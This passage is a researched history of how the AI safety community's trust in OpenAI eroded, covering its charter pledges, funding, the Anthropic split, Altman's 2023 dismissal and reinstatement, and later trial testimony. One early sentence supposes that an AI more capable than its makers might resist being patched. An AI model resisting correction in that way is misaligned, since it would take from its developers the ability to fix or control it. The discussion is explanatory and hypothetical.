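# How the AI safety community lost trust in OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

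## What OpenAI promised and why people worried about AI risk supported it

OpenAI is a San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In its early years it attracted money, staff and cautious goodwill from people who thought advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. They hoped a laboratory whose founders shared that worry would handle the technology better than an ordinary company. Between 2023 and 2026, much of that goodwill turned into distrust. How far OpenAI deserves the distrust depends on what it had promised and which promises its supporters relied on.

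OpenAI set out to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the journalist Andrew Marantz described AGI as a system that can do any cognitive task a person can do, arguably better. An AGI could discover drugs or make breakthroughs in physics, as well as help with emails as a chatbot does.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander gave the example of Google Maps, which has a simple job and tens of millions of daily testers but still occasionally suggests a route over the edge of a cliff. Google then patches the program, but a system more capable than its makers might resist the patch.

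The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and advocates whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. It overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good, though many people belong to only one of the two. Effective altruists reason that a gift with even a small chance of preventing a disaster that would affect all later generations may do more good than one that is more certain to help a smaller cause. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, this reasoning led the EA-linked funder Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025) to fund work on AI risk. It had given more than $110 million for that work by the time it paid for a research centre at Georgetown University.

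### From nonprofit to capped profit

OpenAI's founding announcement (2015) described a nonprofit that would advance AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and it would share any patents with the world. Musk, Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and other backers had committed $1 billion. The founders argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, and that when it did, the world would need a leading lab that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest.

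The nonprofit form also helped OpenAI hire researchers. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman with Marantz for the *New Yorker*, told WNYC Studios that Altman's pitch to top researchers was roughly that OpenAI might not match Google's pay, but its people would be the good guys. According to Marantz, Sutskever turned down $6 million a year at Google.

The founders were less committed to openness than the company's name implied. The copy of the announcement that Conn posted in *OpenAI Announced* (2015) describes AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", while OpenAI's own page now has only "as possible". Alexander was already quoting the shorter form within a week, so the missing "safely" may mean nothing. An early email from Sutskever is stronger evidence. In the passage reposted by Willison (2024), Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to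 building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was right for the time being, "for recruitment purposes".

OpenAI made firmer commitments in its April 2018 Charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI declared that its primary fiduciary duty, the duty to act in someone else's interest, was to humanity. It promised to avoid uses of AI that would harm people or unduly concentrate power, and warned that safety concerns would lead it to publish less.

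In the Charter, OpenAI also made the unusual pledge to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it instead. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The pledge was meant to prevent a final race in which each laboratory skips tests for fear that the other will finish first.

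The pledge had soft edges. It left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was, and the details would wait for case-by-case agreements. Elsewhere in the Charter OpenAI insisted that it had to stay at the cutting edge itself, because safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. It had given itself a reason to race and a promise to stop racing, with no rule for moving from one to the other. (OpenAI left the pledge out of the principles it published in April 2026, as Euronews (2026) reported.)

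Keeping up with the most advanced AI research cost more than donors were likely to give. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) said it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any returns above that would go to the nonprofit. For the first round the multiple was 100, so an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds.

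A cap that high limits returns only if the company becomes one of the most valuable in history. The rules on control mattered more to the safety community. The nonprofit's board governed the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The board then had eight members: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever from the staff, and five outsiders, including Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. OpenAI reserved the right to change the arrangement "as the world changes", but said it was committed to the mission "legally and personally".

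### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, had joined the board through a grant. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $30 million, or $10 million a year for three years, to spend as it liked. In return, Karnofsky would become a director and, with one other board member, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

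Open Philanthropy said openly that it was paying for influence. It thought the money might do some good by itself, but the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy wanted to be near any organisation that was explicitly working towards transformative AI (its term for AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did), was advancing the science and employed top talent. It judged that OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, fitted best. It reasoned that if such AI came within twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

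The grant was much larger than the funder's others in the field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit devoted to alignment, got an eighth as much in October 2017, with a grant of $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

Open Philanthropy also said that before renewing its funding, it would ask whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk, or whether the partnership was tangibly moving it in that direction. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties gave Open Philanthropy an unusually good view of OpenAI but made it harder for the funder to judge the laboratory as an outsider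 would.

### The case for being inside

The grant, and many people's decisions to work at OpenAI, were based on the belief that somebody would build AGI whatever the safety community did, and that careful people could improve the outcome by being present when decisions were made.

Some of the bluntest statements of the first premise are in the comments on Benjamin Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), a blog post that attacked the grant. Andrew Schreiber replied that the race was already on and that OpenAI's part in it was tiny compared with that of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. Schreiber added that governments in East Asia had noticed and would respond. Since nobody could undo the technology, Schreiber argued, the sensible course was to advance safety research as fast as possible, and OpenAI was a boon for that. Another commenter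 pointed out that Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious AI laboratories before OpenAI existed.

The second premise was about influence, both the sort that Karnofsky hoped to have in the boardroom and the sort that comes from reputation. One of the same commenters observed that people had found it easy to ignore MIRI, and would take warnings more seriously from an organisation that was also doing first-rate research.

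Five years later Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI employee, gave a fuller version in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022). He counted about 100 researchers working on capabilities (making systems more powerful), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had recently moved half of his time to safety. Hilton thought that the leadership cared about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) and disagreed with the alignment community largely about facts. The leaders expected AI to improve more gradually than their critics did, were more hopeful that experiments on powerful models would solve alignment, and worried more about bad actors getting AGI first.

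Hilton called OpenAI a great place to work on reducing existential risk, but in the same post he wrote that it should put more into alignment and that, if forced to choose, he would guess that it should slow its capabilities work. The post is good evidence of how things looked to a thoughtful insider in 2022, although Altman and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had read a draft. In March 2026 Hilton added a note that many of the post's claims no longer hold, and warned readers that OpenAI's leaders tend to make misleading statements.

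### The fear of a race

Doubts about OpenAI date from its founding. Six days after the company was announced, Alexander asked readers of Slate Star Codex to imagine two AI developers. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy the human race, and tests for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is faster, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, and the only hope is that the best researchers all join Dr. Good. Alexander argued that open publication would ruin that hope, because Dr. Amoral could download Dr. Good's work and switch it on while Dr. Good was still testing.

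Alexander granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, since the main question would then be who owned it. But he thought it would fail in a "hard takeoff", in which AI went from animal-level to far beyond human ability within weeks or months. Nobody would have time to fix mistakes, and spreading the technology widely would only spread the mistakes. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) reported disagreement within the safety community, where many people had good reason to fear that a small group would control AGI and choose its values.

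Open Philanthropy knew this argument and cited Alexander's post among the sources for its grant. It answered that OpenAI had since become more cautious about publishing, and the Charter confirmed this a year later. But secrecy addressed only half of the worry, because a laboratory that keeps its results to itself is still one more competitor.

Benjamin Hoffman pressed that point. He argued that DeepMind had once had a comfortable lead, which would have let it stop and check its work. With a credible rival, each laboratory had reason to fear the other's haste and to hurry in turn. If neither laboratory was anywhere near superintelligence, he added, the grant still looked like a mistake, because OpenAI was drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from the few groups working directly on the long-run problem.

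Whether he was right depends on how much one extra laboratory speeds up the rest, which nobody can test directly. The commenters had a fair point that the field was crowded by 2017, and OpenAI probably did not start the race. The best evidence that it sped up the race comes from Hilton, an OpenAI researcher who was defending the company in 2022. He judged that the release in 2020 of GPT-3, then the most powerful language model, and OpenAI's decision to sell access to it had significantly increased the field's focus on such models and brought "somewhat of a competitive spirit".

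### The group that left for Anthropic

At the end of 2020, some of the people whose presence had reassured outsiders left OpenAI. OpenAI (2020) announced on December 29 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues for a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Both sides spoke warmly, and Amodei told coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. In 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The company started with $124 million, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021).

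The founders' account of why they left grew harsher with time. In a 2022 conversation that Matuschak quotes in *Anthropic AI*, Dario Amodei described a focused bet on "scaling plus safety", meaning making models larger while making them safe. He told Fortune (2023) that he had wanted to build a more trusted model. Later he focused on the character of OpenAI's leaders. The Decoder reported him as saying that the top leadership made the key decisions on governance, safety studies and releases, and that working for someone whose motives are not sincere means contributing to something bad. According to NDTV, he said that OpenAI talked a lot about doing AI the right way but had not convinced him that it was serious. In a June 2026 interview covered by Business Today (2026), he said he saw no use in arguing with people when "you don't trust them".

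These later statements come from the head of OpenAI's chief competitor, who benefits if people believe them. But people who leave a company on good terms rarely voice their harshest criticisms at the time. An outsider in 2021 could have seen the split as a disagreement about research and products, and many did not see it as a reason to break with OpenAI.

People also disagree about how much safety work left with the group. Hilton reported that none of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time went to Anthropic, and that four were still at OpenAI in August 2022. But that count leaves out the people senior to them, above all Amodei, who had helped set the direction of all research. Hilton also agreed that most of OpenAI's work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, stopped when its leader, Chris Olah, left to co-found Anthropic. It was also ironic,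 for those who had feared a race, that the people most worried about OpenAI's conduct had responded by starting another laboratory.

### What support rested on in early 2023

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made OpenAI famous within weeks and drew public attention to its promises. OpenAI restated them in early 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman pointed to the pledge to assist a rival and to the cap on returns, which he said would keep the company from being tempted to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for profit. He also wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress needed to increase.

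By then, people who worried about AI risk but still gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt were relying on about six things, some of them written commitments and others closer to assumptions.

- OpenAI would have a strong safety team. In 2022 about 30 of its researchers worked on alignment, and in July 2023 it would promise a new team a fixed share of its computing power.
- Its staff could speak freely. Hilton had publicly criticised the company's priorities while working there, with the chief executive's knowledge.
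- It would test carefully before each release. OpenAI called its approach iterative deployment: releasing systems in steps and correcting the problems that use revealed. Altman wrote that the company would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.
- It would accept outside scrutiny. In the Charter it had promised to cooperate with other research and policy institutions. Altman had also sent a draft of his planning post to a critic, who published the notes on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*.
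- Its mission had legal force. The company belonged to a structure under a nonprofit's control, and investors had signed papers that put the mission ahead of their returns.
- The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. If any of the other safeguards gave way, this was the body with the authority to step in.

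## The board's power to dismiss the chief executive and its use in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had been reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. People who had counted on the board as the last safeguard wanted to know why its decision had been reversed so quickly, and whether the directors had had a good reason for it. Much of the evidence on their reasons emerged only in 2025 and 2026, when witnesses testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form.

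### Who could dismiss Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent and held no equity: Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. McCauley and Toner had ties to effective altruism. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Sutskever and the three independent directors together formed a majority.

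The directors who removed Altman had only recently become a majority. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left the board earlier in 2023, and with them it would have had nine members and needed five votes. In sworn testimony from October 2025, posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", because removal was not feasible before then. Altman's supporters can fairly read this as a faction waiting for its chance. It also means that, in the chief scientist's judgement, the board had formal power over the chief executive for most of that year but could not use it.

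When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said the board's "fundamental governance responsibility" was to advance the mission and preserve the principles of the Charter. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners and that its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission. He said the directors choose and evaluate the chief executive, who manages the organization, and may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers had paid Schizer at least $300,000, but this part of his testimony was not unusual.

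The arrangement could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. McCauley testified that when she joined in 2018 she was "cautiously optimistic" about a structure that seemed built to resist investors. When a lawyer asked Sutskever how often he saw McCauley at the office, he said about as often as there were board meetings. Directors who visit that rarely depend heavily on what the chief executive tells them.

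### From November 17 to November 22

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call around noon on Friday, a few minutes before it took effect. Brockman heard within half an hour that he was no longer chairman, though the board wanted him to keep his job. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion since 2019, got about a minute's notice. The board then told the public that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers.

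On Saturday, investors including Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital pressed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but a deadline passed without a deal. At one meeting after the dismissal, the executive team told the board that OpenAI would not survive unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply had some logic, since the Charter put the company's duty to humanity above its own success. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought the answer at that moment was "definitely" no.

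Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei on a call, sounding excited but raising practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He was very unhappy with the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive", and he recalled Toner as the most supportive.

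Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati, whom the board had promoted two days earlier, was trying to bring Altman back. The board instead gave the chief executive's job to Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch, and dozens of employees announced that they were quitting.

Microsoft said on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. The same day, OpenAI's staff circulated a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. In the end 745 of about 770 employees signed it, including Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the board's actions.

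The two sides settled late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday. A week later, Altman and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, set out the terms in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Taylor would chair a board of three, with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, and neither Altman nor Brockman returned to the board for the time being. The new board would also commission an independent review.

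### Why the dismissal did not hold

The directors could vote to dismiss the chief executive, but they did not control most of what made OpenAI valuable. The researchers could leave, and much of the money and computing power came from Microsoft. Nadella later testified that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to go, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Microsoft also offered to match their pay.

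That offer turned the staff letter into a credible threat. Employees who quit in protest normally give up their jobs, but these employees could keep doing the same work for the same pay under the same boss. If the directors held firm, they risked being left with a laboratory that had almost no staff while its research continued at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. A director whose main concern was safety might well have considered that worse than having Altman back.

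Many employees also stood to lose money. Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer, in which employees could sell their equity at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The firing put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead once Altman was back. Employees had signed a promise to put the Charter first, but this did not require them to keep working for a board they did not trust. Nobody has established how much the money influenced those who signed the letter. Some were loyal to Altman, and Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him.

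The staff had also heard almost nothing in the board's defence. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The board offered no evidence in response. Staff were told in an internal memo that the dismissal was not due to "malfeasance", and Shear denied that it was over a disagreement about safety. These statements ruled out the most serious explanations without offering another. Murati herself pressed the directors for a fuller justification and testified that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

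The directors may have stayed silent partly to protect their sources, though this is a guess. Sutskever had sent them his evidence as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Publishing it would have exposed her just after the board had put her in charge. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he avoided the internet for most of that weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's staff.

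After Sutskever changed sides, the board had three of its original four votes and had lost its only senior scientist. He told the court that he had signed the letter to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also had a large stake in OpenAI, which he valued at about $7 billion by May 2026, but he testified that he had not worried about losing it that weekend.

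The old board won some concessions. Altman came back without a board seat and under investigation. D'Angelo stayed, although, according to the *New Yorker*, Altman had repeatedly insisted that everyone who had voted against him should go. But the new board had less experience with AI safety, the problem the nonprofit existed to deal with. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she was concerned the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors who had left.

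### What the directors knew, and from whom

Sutskever wrote the longest case against Altman. He had been talking to the three independent directors about Altman, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo on Altman and wrote a separate one criticising Brockman. He kept both from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". On the first page of the memo on Altman, Sutskever accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever said in 2025 that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination".

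In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the *New Yorker*. It drew on memos by Dario Amodei and on about 70 pages of internal messages, documents and photographs that Sutskever and others had compiled. (The Brockman memo may account for the difference in length.) According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), they found "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" in this material rather than a single decisive offence. Some directors had concluded from it that Altman could not be trusted with a role that might affect the future of humanity. On WNYC Studios, the reporters treated the firing, which they called "the blip", as key to understanding the problems with his leadership. Sutskever and Amodei both now run companies that compete with OpenAI, though Sutskever wrote his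 memo before he had one.

Sutskever's answers to OpenAI's lawyer weakened his memo by showing that he had not checked some of its claims with the people involved. He had written that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another executive, but he never asked Lightcap. He had also relied on Murati for the claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, and he never asked Brockman. He did not speak to Jason Kwon, the executive at the centre of one of the most serious allegations, or to Diane Yoon, who had been present at some of the meetings he described. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He could not recall the directors discussing whether to interview any of them. He told the lawyer he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand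 knowledge".

The memo is therefore good evidence of what the directors had read when they voted, but much weaker evidence of what Altman had done. Where Sutskever's and Murati's accounts agree, they often come from only one witness. Murati's sworn testimony in 2026 about her own dealings with Altman is stronger evidence than the screenshots she had passed on.

### Candour and oversight

The board said on the day that it dismissed Altman for a lack of candour, and this is the reason that later testimony best supports. Murati testified that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he had at times deceived her. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). "I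 was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she added. Outside court, in 2024, Toner had also said that Altman concealed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund and gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT came out, told the court that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without "any semblance of board communication". She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so her evidence alone would not count for much. But Toner, who was also on the board at the time, described the same event, and Zilis had left the board before it voted to remove Altman.

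Toner and McCauley also accused Altman of obstructing oversight. Toner said that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving both Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board. McCauley said that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and she grouped its concerns into resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries of OpenAI's senior leaders.

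This complaint is hard to separate from the one about candour. The board connected them in its first statement, when it said that Altman's lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". A board that gets most of its information from the chief executive cannot supervise him once it stops believing him.

### Management disorder

Much of what Sutskever wrote could describe a dispute among executives at any company. He accused Altman of pitting Daniela Amodei against Murati. He faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and added in his deposition that Altman should have refused outright. He also thought Altman had lied by telling him and Jakub Pachocki, the research director, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Sutskever had a personal stake in the dispute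 because Altman had reduced his role in October 2023.

McCauley, whose account was broader, said that Altman's behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events" and that the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty. Murati said that he was "creating chaos" and had undermined her as technology chief.

Yet Murati wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Of all the testimony, this is the hardest to reconcile with the board's decision, because she had more direct experience of the conduct in question than any of the independent directors. Her position was consistent with her complaints, since she could think him deceptive and still judge that removing him the way the board did would do more damage than keeping him. But if the main source of the evidence did not think it justified dismissal, the directors needed to explain why they did, and they never persuaded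 her.

### How far the firing was about safety

In November 2023, many people assumed that the directors had seen something dangerous. News reports connected the firing to Q*, a research project on mathematical reasoning that some staff considered a breakthrough and had reportedly raised with the board. The system reportedly did arithmetic at a grade-school level. Shear denied at the time that a disagreement over safety was behind the firing, and the directors and Murati later testified under oath to other reasons for the breakdown in relations with Altman. Murati, who wanted Altman back, was the executive in charge of OpenAI's safety functions.

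The best evidence that the dismissal was connected to safety involves GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released that month. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that was to approve certain releases. According to Futurism, Murati said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. But Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

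Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Schizer did not establish that Altman had done this, but his answer shows how a dispute about honesty could also be about safety. The directors had to rely on Altman's word about safety procedures, among other things, and they no longer trusted him.

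The evidence supports the view that the directors thought Altman's behaviour would make them unable to act if a dangerous system ever came along. It does not support the claim that they fired him to stop a particular system. Sutskever testified that Altman's behaviour did not help OpenAI towards any "grand goal", and he counted safe AGI among those goals. McCauley said that the board's doubts about its oversight were growing when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

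### The WilmerHale review

The review that Altman had agreed to began on December 8, 2023, when Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives and other witnesses. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board had fired Altman because trust between them had broken down. It found that the decision had not been driven by concerns about product safety or security, the speed of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. They had acted too quickly for a full inquiry, told no key stakeholders in advance, and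 given Altman no chance to respond. WilmerHale found that the decision fell within the board's "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI's new board treated this as a vindication and expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, but the findings were more mixed. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement had "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, and the reason given in that statement was Altman's lack of candour with the board. The list of things that had not worried the directors includes statements to customers and investors, but not statements to the directors themselves. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board to have acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024). The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" also doesn't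 show that the dismissal was unjustified, since a board may dismiss a chief executive for much less than conduct that leaves it no choice.

The summary did not state whether Altman had misled the board, which was what mattered most to outsiders. It neither listed the alleged deceptions nor gave a finding on any of them, and OpenAI never published a full report. It is unclear how much WilmerHale put in writing. The press wrote at the time that the lawyers had submitted a report, while OpenAI's summary mentions only that they briefed the committee several times. The *New Yorker* reported that many employees and executives had expected a written report to come out. Altman recalled that the directors who joined after the review had received oral briefings on it, but someone involved disputed this.

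The reviewers' independence is also debatable. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a harsh finding would have called that deal into question. However, Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

Altman rejoined the board as soon as the review was over, less than four months after the settlement had kept him off it. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, who all had experience of running large organisations, joined as new directors. OpenAI also adopted new governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, created a board committee on its mission, and opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline for staff and contractors. The hotline was a sensible response to the old board's dependence on the chief executive for information.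 But none of these changes would stop employees and investors from overturning another dismissal as they had the first.

### Altman's replies

Altman denies that he was dishonest. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he told the jury in May 2026, adding that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" but had only wanted to build safe AI and distribute it. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He also criticised how the board had handled his removal and said he did not know of some of the specific accusations, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. William Savitt, one of OpenAI's lawyers, called the case against him "character assassination".

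Altman's complaint about the board's procedure is well founded, and both WilmerHale and Sutskever support it. The directors relied on second-hand claims they had not checked and did not hear his side. "Misunderstandings" is a less convincing explanation for the rest of the dispute. A misunderstanding might explain how one executive came away from a conversation with the wrong idea, but not why the board learned from social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT.

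Altman called the firing "an incredible betrayal". He said he could have had a much easier life at Microsoft, but came back, at the board's invitation, because he cared about the mission and the people. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed him on the conditions he had set, which included replacing the old board with one that Nadella approved of.

Molo also played the jury a clip from a 2024 podcast. The host had asked Altman whether he trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first. Altman replied that no one person should have total control over it and that a robust system of governance was needed. He acknowledged that the board had the legal power to fire him but said that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure".

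When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him next, Altman pointed out that the old board had, technically, fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. This is legally correct. The directors did all three within five days, and they rehired him and appointed their successors after nearly every employee had threatened to leave.

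## The directors linked to effective altruism, before and after the firing

Two of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Investors and commentators soon blamed the movement for the firing, which some called a coup. The charge was damaging to a community that had hoped to influence AI companies by serving on their boards.

### How Toner and McCauley reached the board

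Toner discovered effective altruism as a student in Melbourne. She worked for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, and then for Open Philanthropy. There she was a senior research analyst who advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI, according to *Helen Toner*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In 2017 she recommended some of Open Philanthropy's grants, including $1.5 million for a law school in Los Angeles to work on the governance of advanced AI. After nine months in Beijing, she became CSET's director of strategy in January 2019. Open Philanthropy had funded the new centre with $55 million over five years.

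Karnofsky invited Toner to take over his seat on OpenAI's board in late 2021. He said he had a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to launch Anthropic, a competitor, where she was president. Toner's appointment removed the most obvious conflict, but the seat had gone from the head of Open Philanthropy to one of his former analysts. Although she no longer worked there and its three-year grant to OpenAI had run out, it was easy to see her as Open Philanthropy's representative.

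McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with a background in robotics, joined the board in November 2018, when Karnofsky was already a director. She was tied to the movement mainly through its charities, having served as a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures, the organisation that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who cast the other two votes, had no such role. D'Angelo sat on the board of Asana, a software company co-founded by Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, but that was a business connection between two early Facebook employees. Sutskever worried about the dangers of AI as much as anyone on the board, which may be why outsiders often grouped him with Toner and McCauley. *OpenAI the future is looking great for AI less so for humanity*, a commentary from the Swiss business school IMD,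 described all three as known to be concerned about AI's possible harms. That was accurate, but many people with that concern have no connection to effective altruism.

### The claim of a coup

Altman and Brockman reportedly used the word "coup" in phone calls to staff that weekend. Others linked the firing to effective altruism. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, called the movement the directors' "religion" and wrote that misapplying it could have set back the benefits of AI.

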